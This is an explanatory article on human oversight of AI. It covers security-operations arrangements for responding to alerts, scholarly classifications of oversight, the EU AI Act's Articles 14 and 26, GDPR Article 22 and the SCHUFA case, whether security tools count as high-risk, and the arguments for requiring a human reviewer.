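# Human oversight requirements in AI regulation, and the case for combining AI with people and process in security

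## What human oversight and "people, process and technology" mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of a running AI system by people who have the information, skill, authority and time to correct or stop it. Some laws now require it, including the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems. In computer security, the phrase "people, process and technology" refers to the view that security depends on staff, procedures and tools working together. Both ideas apply whenever an organisation uses an AI system to help defend its network, because someone must decide what the system may do alone and what must wait for a person.

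### A suspicious sign-in

In a typical case, monitoring software at a manufacturing firm raises an alert at two in the morning about a payroll clerk's account. Someone has signed in from a country where the clerk has never worked and has begun forwarding her mail to an outside address. A thief may have her password, or she may be on holiday and sending herself documents. Locking the account would stop a thief, but if there is no thief, it would only shut out the clerk, perhaps on the day she has to pay the staff.

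The alert goes to the firm's security operations centre, the team that monitors its systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. The team starts with triage, sorting alerts into those to dismiss, investigate or act on. If the alert looks real, the next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by disconnecting a computer or locking an account. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes a staffing model in which junior analysts do the initial triage and a more senior tier investigates and carries out containment. The volume of alerts is a major reason firms bring AI into this work. The paper cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

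The firm could divide the job between analyst and software in at least four ways. In the simplest, a person decides with AI advice. The software scores the alert, gathers the clerk's recent sign-ins on one screen and may suggest locking the account. An analyst reads this, makes her own enquiries and locks the account herself if she thinks she should.

The firm could instead add an approval step, where the system waits until a person says yes. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts through software tools with little step-by-step instruction, investigates and prepares the lock, and the analyst approves or rejects it. Microsoft has a similar product in preview, an agent that investigates up to 100 risky user accounts per run, writes up the risk and recommends a remedy, which an administrator must approve.

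A veto window makes action the default. The system announces that it will lock the account in ten minutes, and it does so unless the analyst objects.

The firm can also let the AI act unattended within limits that people set in advance and can revise. Suppose the head of security decided months earlier that the software may lock ordinary staff accounts on strong evidence, but may never lock the accounts that run the production line. The software can then lock the clerk's account at 2.01 without anyone's approval. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security software, works roughly like this. It suspends a compromised account without asking anyone, but customers can exempt particular accounts, devices and network addresses beforehand, and their staff can undo any action afterwards.

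Suppose the analyst has stepped out and nobody answers. The account stays open until she returns if the AI can only advise or must wait for approval, but it locks if the AI works under a veto window or limits set in advance.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human oversight by whether the decision would happen without the person. They object that the common spatial metaphor of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" obscures this distinction, which they consider the one that matters. A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop when the system acts by default and the person can prevent, modify or override what it does. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

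By this test, the analyst with AI advice and the analyst with an approval button play the same causal part, even though the first does an hour's work and the second clicks once. A sign-off is a gate if the lock requires it, even if nobody ever refuses. The analyst with a veto window is on the loop. If she reads the evidence, agrees with it and lets the ten minutes run out, she has made no causal difference to this lock. Baum and Laux point out that her watching still matters, because she would have stopped a bad lock.

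The classification divides again by when a person corrects the system. Live correction ("synchronous" in Baum and Laux's vocabulary) is the veto, where the analyst steps in while the system is dealing with the clerk's account. Periodic correction ("asynchronous") happens when a colleague reviews the week's locks on Friday, finds that six of nine hit employees on holiday, and raises the evidence threshold. The review comes too late for those six employees and changes only later locks. The head of security made a correction in advance ("anticipatory") when she wrote the list of exempt accounts.

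Live correction differs from periodic correction in that a person can step in before the particular decision takes effect, however many hours that allows. If account locks queue overnight and take effect at seven unless a reviewer cancels them, the correction is slow but still live. An undo button doesn't fit neatly into either category. The analyst who reopens the clerk's account at eight reverses that particular lock, but only after it has been in effect for six hours.

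Every design choice limits what a system later does, so Baum and Laux distinguish correction in advance from ordinary product design. They require that people set the limits for a live system, with a particular place of use in mind, and above all that those people can inspect the results and revise the limits. A threshold that the software's maker has fixed permanently is therefore design, while the head of security's list is correction in advance as long as she can still change it.

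A person's role depends on the decision being made, so one product can involve several roles. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though the driver may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Microsoft's preview agent also mixes roles. An administrator must approve every remedy it suggests, but nobody can pause or stop a run once it has started, and a run on 100 users can take ten to fifteen minutes.

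### From approval to veto

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale running from human control to full automation. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it by distinguishing four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. At level 5 of the scale, the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object and otherwise goes ahead. These are adjacent levels on the scale, but Baum and Laux see a change in the kind of role the person has, from approving an action before it can happen to being able to stop it.

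At level 5, the system locks the clerk's account only if the analyst approves, while at level 6 it locks the account unless she vetoes the lock in time. If she doesn't respond, a possible thief keeps access at level 5, and a clerk who may be innocent is locked out at level 6. The analyst's task also changes. With an approval step, she needs a reason to lock the account and can take her time finding one while the account stays open. With a veto window, she has to find a reason not to lock it before the window closes.

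The same reversal can happen without AI. Sophos, a security company, sells the services of a human response team, and customers who choose its "Collaborate" mode decide how to respond. By default, the team does not act if no one answers, but customers can tick a box that lets it act by itself if it has tried to phone every listed contact and no one has acknowledged.

A continuous scale hides the break more thoroughly than a stepped one. Mohsin and colleagues express the autonomy of a security tool as a number *A* between 0 and 1:

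*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the tool, each between 0 and 1, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Human involvement, *H*, is 1 − *A*. Suppose locking the clerk's account has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.3, *A* is 0.58, in the band (about 0.4 to 0.6) where the tool waits for approval of critical actions. If trust rises to 0.5, *A* becomes 0.70, in the band (about 0.7 to 0.8) where the tool acts and analysts supervise. *H* falls only from 0.42 to 0.30, but the tool can now lock the account without an analyst's approval. The labels add little clarity, because Mohsin and colleagues head the higher band "Human-in-the-Loop" but elsewhere call both bands "human-on-the-loop".

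Shneiderman (2020) raises a different objection to the old scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, which is that a single line can represent only situations in which more automation brings less human control. He separates the two and aims for high levels of both. In his view, a firm that works with limits set in advance may have a great deal of automation and a good deal of control if its staff write the limits, see each lock and can reverse it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and names a risk for each imbalance: over-automation, with much automation and little control, and over-control, with the reverse. Separating the two is a useful correction, but neither scale shows whether the lock waits for the analyst.

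### Being present and overseeing

An analyst can be assigned to approve or stop an AI system's actions without actually overseeing it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions a person needs to achieve it.

The analyst needs causal power, meaning that her click has to change what happens to the account. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely ignores objections. She also needs enough knowledge of the situation, and she cannot learn from a risk score of 87 that the clerk booked leave last week. She needs the self-control to choose a course of action and follow it through, which may be beyond someone at the end of a double shift. Lastly, her intentions have to fit the role. If her bonus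 depends on how fast she clears the queue, she has a reason to approve everything. Time pressure can undo more than one of these conditions, because she cannot learn enough to judge in five seconds or even press the button in a fraction of a second.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An analyst who lacks them is not morally responsible, whatever duties her job description gives her. The organisation has assigned her responsibility for preventing harm without giving her the means to do it, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls an illusion of human control.

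Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system performs well and reliably, because people then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. An analyst who has approved two hundred correct account locks in a row may approve the next one without reading it. She is still in the loop in the full causal sense, because the account would have stayed open without her approval.

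Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared and placed to monitor a system and to intervene where that substantially reduces risk. Oversight in this sense is a demanding form of being on the loop. The distinction between being in the loop and on it matters legally, because they read Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring a person inside the decision and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring an effective supervisor outside it. They allow one analyst to hold both positions, approving individual locks while also watching for signs that the agent has gone wrong. But they treat this as a design problem, since an analyst who works inside a process can lose the critical distance she needs to supervise it.

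Part of their remedy is to spread the work, and Gaube and colleagues describe three kinds of oversight that do this. The night analyst provides real-time oversight when dealing with the clerk's account. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together, as the Friday reviewer does, and can lead to retraining the model or redesigning the task. Compliance oversight checks whether the whole arrangement meets legal and contractual requirements. Sterz and colleagues define oversight more narrowly. A supervisor may also have to monitor a system's general performance or make engineering decisions, but they do not count those tasks as oversight. The broader definition suits security better because much of the correction there happens before or after the event.

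### People, process and technology in the account case

Mohsin and colleagues describe a security operations centre as a unit that brings together personnel, processes and technology, and the case of the clerk's account involves all three. The people are the analyst, the head of security who wrote the limits, and the clerk, who could settle the matter by answering her phone. The technology includes the sign-in log, the model that scored the alert, the agent that investigated it and the directory of accounts that enforces a lock. The process is what the firm has agreed about how the people and technology work together: whom to ring before locking an account, who may approve a lock when the analyst is away, how long a veto window lasts, and how the clerk regains access on Monday. In *The Future of Incident Response*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes security as a combination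 of people, process and technology in changing ratios.

The four arrangements could share the same staff and much of the same software. They differ mostly in process, some of which is stored as settings, and a setting's name can mislead. In Microsoft's Defender software, for example, automatic attack disruption can act without manual approval even on a group of devices that an administrator has set to the "Semi" automation level, a name that suggests the software will require approval first.

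Procedures and tools can also work against each other. Microsoft warns customers about automation that regularly checks that every active employee has a working account. This otherwise sensible check could reopen the clerk's account during an attack, shortly after the security software locked it.

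## What the rules require, and whether they cover security tools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, but not of most other systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Suppose the manufacturing firm buys software that ranks job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The software company is the provider and must build the software to meet Article 14. The firm is the deployer and must follow Article 26 when using it.

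### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not require a recruiter, for example, to approve each ranking, so a system that acts by default can comply if someone can supervise it effectively.

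Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. This covers both intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a cut-off score without opening an application.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the product where that is technically feasible, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could add a screen that shows why an applicant ranked low, and the deployer could have a trained recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. The paragraph contains no scale, so a provider cannot tell from it how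 much oversight a given degree of autonomy requires.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to rest in a safe state.

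The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five items. The list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and knowledge of the situation, but it leaves out the overseer's motives. The item on automation bias requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, not that they resist it.

Article 14 appears to allow systems that act faster than anyone could object, because reversing an output is one of the abilities it lists. An overseer who can undo the result and stop the system has some of the required powers, even if she could not have stepped in beforehand. Whether that oversight is proportionate depends on how much of the harm she can undo. Limits set in advance would probably not be enough by themselves, since paragraph 1 requires effective oversight during use.

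Paragraph 5 is the exception to this permissive design. It applies to remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If the law allowed a shop to run such a system at all, the shop would need two people to confirm a match before ejecting a customer because of it, while a police force might not need this check before acting on a match. The exemption therefore covers the uses in which a false match could lead to arrest or removal from the country.

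### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployers' part in oversight. They must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the necessary support. Authority matters because a provider can supply a working override button but cannot ensure that a recruiter's manager will let her press it.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months in most cases. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act specifies, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Where an Annex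 III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

Article 26 leaves the firm free to organise its own resources and sets no number of reviewers, minimum time per case or maximum caseload. That flexibility is sensible for a rule that covers both hospitals and small employers, but it makes weak compliance easy to present as adequate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight. A chart may show who holds authority, but it cannot show whether that person has been trained or has enough time to exercise it.

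### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. Their duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are, or protect, a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The amended Article 113 sets both dates for the sections of the Act that contain these articles.

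One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that the technical standards telling providers how to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to assess compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, gives the result as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it affects where they apply. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For example, machinery law will set the oversight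 rules for AI that stops a robot arm when someone walks into its path. For several other kinds of product, the Commission may limit how Article 14 applies where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

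Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each automated decision without reviewing it.

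The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the same problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a figure and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank usually could not explain the score and the agency could disclaim the decision.

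After SCHUFA, a decision can still count as automated even if a person takes the last step. A court would look at how much that person's decision depended on the score. SCHUFA involved one organisation passing a score to another, and it is less clear how far the reasoning extends to a score passed between departments of the same employer.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new wording would, among other things, make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. The proposal belongs to a package on data law that is separate from the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act. That amendment expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specified provisions on processing personal data. Article 22 keeps its original wording unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

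Oversight that satisfies one article may not satisfy the other. Suppose the firm's software rejects applicants automatically while a well-trained recruiter watches, with the power to reverse any rejection. That could be good oversight under Article 14, but a rejection she plays no part in is still a decision based solely on automated processing under Article 22. Now suppose she must sign every rejection, and does so after reading the application, but the software gives her no way to notice that it marks down everyone with a career break. This may satisfy Article 22, because a person really decided, but it would not satisfy Article 14.

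Baum and Laux argue that well-built corrective oversight, the kind Article 14 calls for, can protect people better than a mandatory sign-off. One reason, suggested by the career-break example, is that a recruiter reviewing applications one at a time may find each rejection defensible, while a colleague who compares a thousand of them can see the pattern and stop it. But this advantage depends on the oversight being well built. Corrective oversight doesn't guarantee, as a required sign-off does, that a person must approve each rejection before it takes effect, and an applicant has no easy way to tell whether anyone was watching.

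### Britain, South Korea and California

Britain loosened its version of Article 22 when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. It must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement. It does not define "meaningful", except to require organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

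South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and is closer to the EU's AI Act in structure. It identifies "high-impact" AI by field, including energy supply, drinking water production, hiring and loan screening, and requires the businesses responsible to provide for human management and supervision. The statute's text gives no test for whether that supervision is good enough. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

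California has the most precise definition of human involvement. The state privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, healthcare and employment. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

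If a reviewer meets California's test, the technology falls outside the rules, so the business does not have to give notice or offer the opt-out that the rules often require. Meaningful human involvement has a similar effect in Britain and under the GDPR. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can matter only at the margin, as evidence that the system does a minor or preparatory task, and a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by adding a required human step. California's approach gives a business a strong reason to employ a real reviewer, but also a reason to describe a nominal one as real. The EU's approach avoids this second incentive, but it classifies a system the same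 way whether its users are careful or careless.

### Are security tools high-risk?

The Next Web's *Why 2026 will be the year of governed cybersecurity AI* (March 2026) describes high-risk AI as "a category that encompasses many security automation tools". The article draws much of its detail from a security vendor and does not identify which high-risk use would cover those tools. Its claim about them is much harder to support than its date for the Act's main obligations, 2 August 2026, which was correct when the article appeared.

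Annex III contains eight areas, and the list of uses within them is exhaustive until the Commission formally changes it. Cybersecurity is not one of the eight areas. Security tools would most likely be covered under critical infrastructure, which includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

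Under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but lacks the force of an article. However, the Commission's draft guidelines follow this one closely and give four examples of AI outside the category: a honeypot (a decoy that attracts attackers) that neutralises threats in real time, a tool that engages with attackers to learn their methods, a system that helps detect unauthorised access, and one that identifies suspicious email addresses and stolen data. The law firm McCann FitzGerald interprets the draft the same way in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

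The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page adds an example from an electricity grid. An AI system monitors the grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff, and it operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid. The Commission places this system outside the high-risk category, but includes AI used in cameras, radar and drone control to guard the grid's perimeter, because these directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Only the perimeter AI would have to meet Article 14, although physical and network intruders may want to cause the same blackout.

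The distinction is not always that clear. In the same list, AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The draft guidelines also exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which seems inconsistent with their treatment of the perimeter cameras. The draft's examples are not exhaustive, and the Commission published it for consultation in May 2026, before lawmakers settled the amended definition of a safety component.

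Other high-risk categories cover a few security products. Remote biometric identification at a factory gate would be high-risk and subject to the two-person check. *Annex III* excludes biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so face recognition that only unlocks the clerk's laptop is exempt. The high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes AI used to detect financial fraud.

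Security tools may also count as high-risk through product law, under Annex I. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on a Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. The 2026 amendment seems to weaken that reading. A product no longer meets the condition for high-risk status under Annex I if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks other than those to health and safety. A wireless router that needed the assessment only because of its network protection would presumably not be high-risk under Annex I.

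The Next Web's statement is therefore wrong for most of the automation it describes, such as sorting alerts, correlating logs and gathering background for an investigation. The article also mentions software that ranks "anomalous identities" by risk, which deserves more caution because many of those identities in a firm's network are employees.

### Case one: a malware filter

A manufacturing firm might use AI to inspect email attachments and delete those it classifies as malicious. No category in Annex III of the AI Act covers this use, so the Act's oversight articles do not apply. This would be true even if the firm supplied electricity, because the filter is used only for cybersecurity. The firm can let the filter delete files without human supervision, and the provider need not build a stop button, though customers would probably insist on one.

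The same reasoning applies to the software that locks the payroll clerk's account, as long as it protects the firm's systems and nobody uses it to assess her work. The firm can choose any of the four arrangements, from AI advice to limits set in advance, without breaching Article 14. A lock that lasts until morning would be unlikely to affect her significantly enough to trigger Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 could apply if a self-employed courier were locked out for weeks from the platform account that is her only access to work.

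California's regulations have much the same effect. They exclude firewalls, anti-virus and anti-malware software by name from automated decision-making technology, provided these tools do not replace human decision-making.

One duty in the AI Act applies to all AI systems, including the malware filter. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate and use AI for them. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy or guarantee any particular level for an individual. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that analysts understand the ordinary security AI they use.

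### Case two: an insider-threat score used to discipline staff

The firm also runs software that gives each employee a daily risk score, based on when she signs in, the files she copies and the sites she visits. The security team uses it to find people who may be stealing designs. Later, the personnel department starts asking for the scores when it considers warnings and dismissals.

Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. The European Commission interprets both uses broadly in its draft. Monitoring or evaluation is enough, even if pay and contracts stay the same, and the draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of assessing behaviour. A dismissal also counts if a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output, which is close to the Court's approach in SCHUFA.

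The draft excludes systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" to guard the company's assets and other property, or for medical or safety purposes. The security team's original use could qualify for this exclusion. Once the personnel department uses the score to judge employees, the exclusion no longer applies and the system is high-risk.

"Exclusively" may be difficult to apply. A successful search for stolen designs will often end in a dismissal, and the draft does not explain whether that result turns asset protection into an employment use. The firm would have a better case if investigators treated a high score only as a reason to investigate, established independently what the employee had copied, and gave personnel staff those facts without the score. Its case would be poor if the score appeared in the employee's disciplinary file.

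The provider also could not use the Act's exemption for systems that do only minor work. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has completed, checks past decisions for unusual patterns or prepares material for an assessment. The Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task when it bears on a decision. The exemption is also never available for a system that profiles people, and a score that predicts which employees are likely to steal is profiling. Splitting the product into modules would not help, because the Commission assesses linked components as a whole, including AI agents that coordinate their actions, if their combined output materially influences an individual decision.

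The change of purpose could also make the firm legally responsible as the system's provider. Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, notes that a company takes on the provider's obligations if it changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The firm would then have to meet the design duties of Article 14 for software it did not write. The original provider must ordinarily hand over documentation and give technical help, but the amended Article 25 exempts it if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Vendors of insider-threat software therefore have a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

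From December 2027, before using the score this way, the firm would have to inform its workers and their representatives and assign oversight to someone competent to challenge the result. If managers dismissed people simply because of high scores, Article 22 of the GDPR would already be an obstacle.

A small change in design can keep a similar tool out of the high-risk category. The Commission's example is software that warns a worker she may be about to send information to the wrong recipient. It is not high-risk if only the worker sees the warning and the design does not pressure her to be more productive.

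### Case three: AI controlling a water plant

A waterworks uses AI to set the chlorine dose and the pressure in its mains. Too little chlorine can leave dangerous bacteria in the water, and too much can poison people. The Commission already counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component, and the case for counting a system that keeps the chlorine dose within safe bounds is at least as strong.

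The amended Act excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, but the next paragraph of the same article overrides the exclusion wherever failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, calls this the "consequence-based route". A provider therefore cannot keep a dangerous controller out of the category by describing it as a way to save chemicals and energy.

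The amended definition probably covers an AI controller whose failure could poison people, even though the controller runs the plant. Recital 55 describes safety components as things the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as a fire alarm in a data centre, but the definition contains no such limit. The Commission would also consider any backup that directly protects the plant and could prevent the harm, so an independent chlorine monitor that closes a valve at a fixed limit would weaken the case for treating the AI as high-risk.

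Classification also depends on who runs the plant. In the Commission's draft, the category applies only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU law on resilience. The same software dosing the same chemical could therefore be high-risk in a city but exempt in a small town. A provider may not know which customers are critical entities, because that status can be confidential. The Commission suggests that providers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that a critical operator can require compliance in its contract without explaining why.

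If the system is high-risk, Article 14 requires more than an off switch. A plant is not in a safe state when dosing stops, so the operators need a fallback, such as a fixed dose or manual control, and enough practice to use it. The system must also let them interpret a recommended dose and recognise an abnormal one.

Security software in the same plant is harder to classify. A tool that watches the office network and alerts an analyst is outside the category, like the Commission's example from the electricity grid. A tool that can disconnect the dosing controller when it suspects an intruder is less clear. Its sole purpose is cybersecurity, which suggests that it is exempt under recital 55. But a false alarm could interrupt the treatment of drinking water, and the amended Article 6 treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's examples do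 not resolve this conflict. The grid tool only alerts people and operates independently of the physical controls, and the honeypot on the Commission's list acts in real time, but on attackers who have entered a decoy.

Until the Commission or a court settles the question, an operator of critical infrastructure would be prudent to treat a security tool that can disconnect the controller as high-risk, or to remove that ability. Neither choice would require the operator to have a person approve every disconnection, because Article 14 requires effective supervision but does not specify its form.

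## The case for requiring a human

Legislators and scholars who defend oversight duties rely on four arguments. People can catch errors that a system's designers missed. A person affected by a decision deserves to explain their reasons to a human who can change it. Someone must be answerable when a decision does harm. And power over people should stay under democratic control. These arguments have different premises, and human oversight that satisfies one may do nothing for another.

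The recitals of the AI Act give several reasons for human oversight. One is that systems make errors, so in recital 73 lawmakers want overseers who can intervene to avoid harm or stop a system that isn't performing as intended. In recital 27 they connect oversight with human dignity and personal autonomy. In recital 61 they insist that the final decision in a court must remain a human activity, without making this depend on how well judges decide. Recital 1 adds a commercial aim, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, overseers who detect errors and discriminatory outcomes should make AI systems worth trusting, which should encourage organisations to adopt them. That trust would be misplaced if the overseers didn't detect these problems.

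Regulators seldom state what they want the human to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine possible roles. A person may correct a system's mistakes, take over or shut it down when it fails, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear the blame. A person may also serve to slow a process down. For example, requiring human approval of each trade would slow high-frequency trading. The remaining roles are to link the system to its users, to preserve a job, and to show that something has been done. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop serve this last purpose.

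### When the machine is right more often

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 disability claims a year. It tests an AI system against its officials, and a panel of specialists with ample time establishes the correct answers. The officials are right 90% of the time and the AI 96%, so replacing the officials with the AI would cut wrong decisions from 1,000 to 400 a year. One of the 400 concerns a roofer with epilepsy. The AI refuses his claim because his file shows no hospital visits in two years. His sister looks after him at home when he has a seizure, which the file does not mention.

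The AI Act classes such a system as high-risk. Lawmakers note in recital 58 that claimants typically depend on the money and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. But of the four arguments for requiring a human, the argument from errors is clearly weak here, because the office would be asking a less accurate human to correct a more accurate system.

Whether that can work depends on which decisions the official reverses. Let *p* be the share of decisions the AI gets right, *h* the share of its wrong decisions that she reverses, and *f* the share of its right decisions that she reverses by mistake. If she checks every decision, she reduces the total number of errors only if

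(1 − *p*)*h* > *pf*, or equivalently *h*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.96, the right-hand side is 24, so she must be more than 24 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If she reverses half of the 400 wrong decisions and 3% of the 9,600 right ones, the office ends up with 488 errors, more than the 400 the AI makes alone. If she reverses only 1% of the right ones, it ends up with 296. An official who ignored the AI's answers and decided every claim afresh, with the usual 90% accuracy, would return the office to 1,000 errors. The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves, reaching 99 when the AI is right 99% of the time.

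An official who is less accurate than the AI overall can therefore still improve the result if she knows when to distrust it. She is most likely to know when she has information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction, and give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct the estimate, even if the software judges the risk better than she does for everyone else. Designers may also fail to foresee how people will use a system. Andrews notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, presented human oversight in its 2019 AI principles as a way to prevent problems from misuse and unintended uses.

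The argument from errors is much easier to make when the machine is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no person had reviewed them, compared with 44% when someone had. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but almost any check helps when a system is wrong 93% of the time. By the formula above, even a reviewer who decided each case by coin toss would have reduced the errors. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

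### A human who can hear reasons

In European law, the right to a human decision goes back to a French statute. *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978 on Data Processing* (1978) prohibited public and private decisions that appraised a person's conduct solely through automatic processing of data describing their profile or personality. Court judgments appraising conduct could not be based on such processing even in part. The Act also gave people the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. These rules applied regardless of how accurate the processing was.

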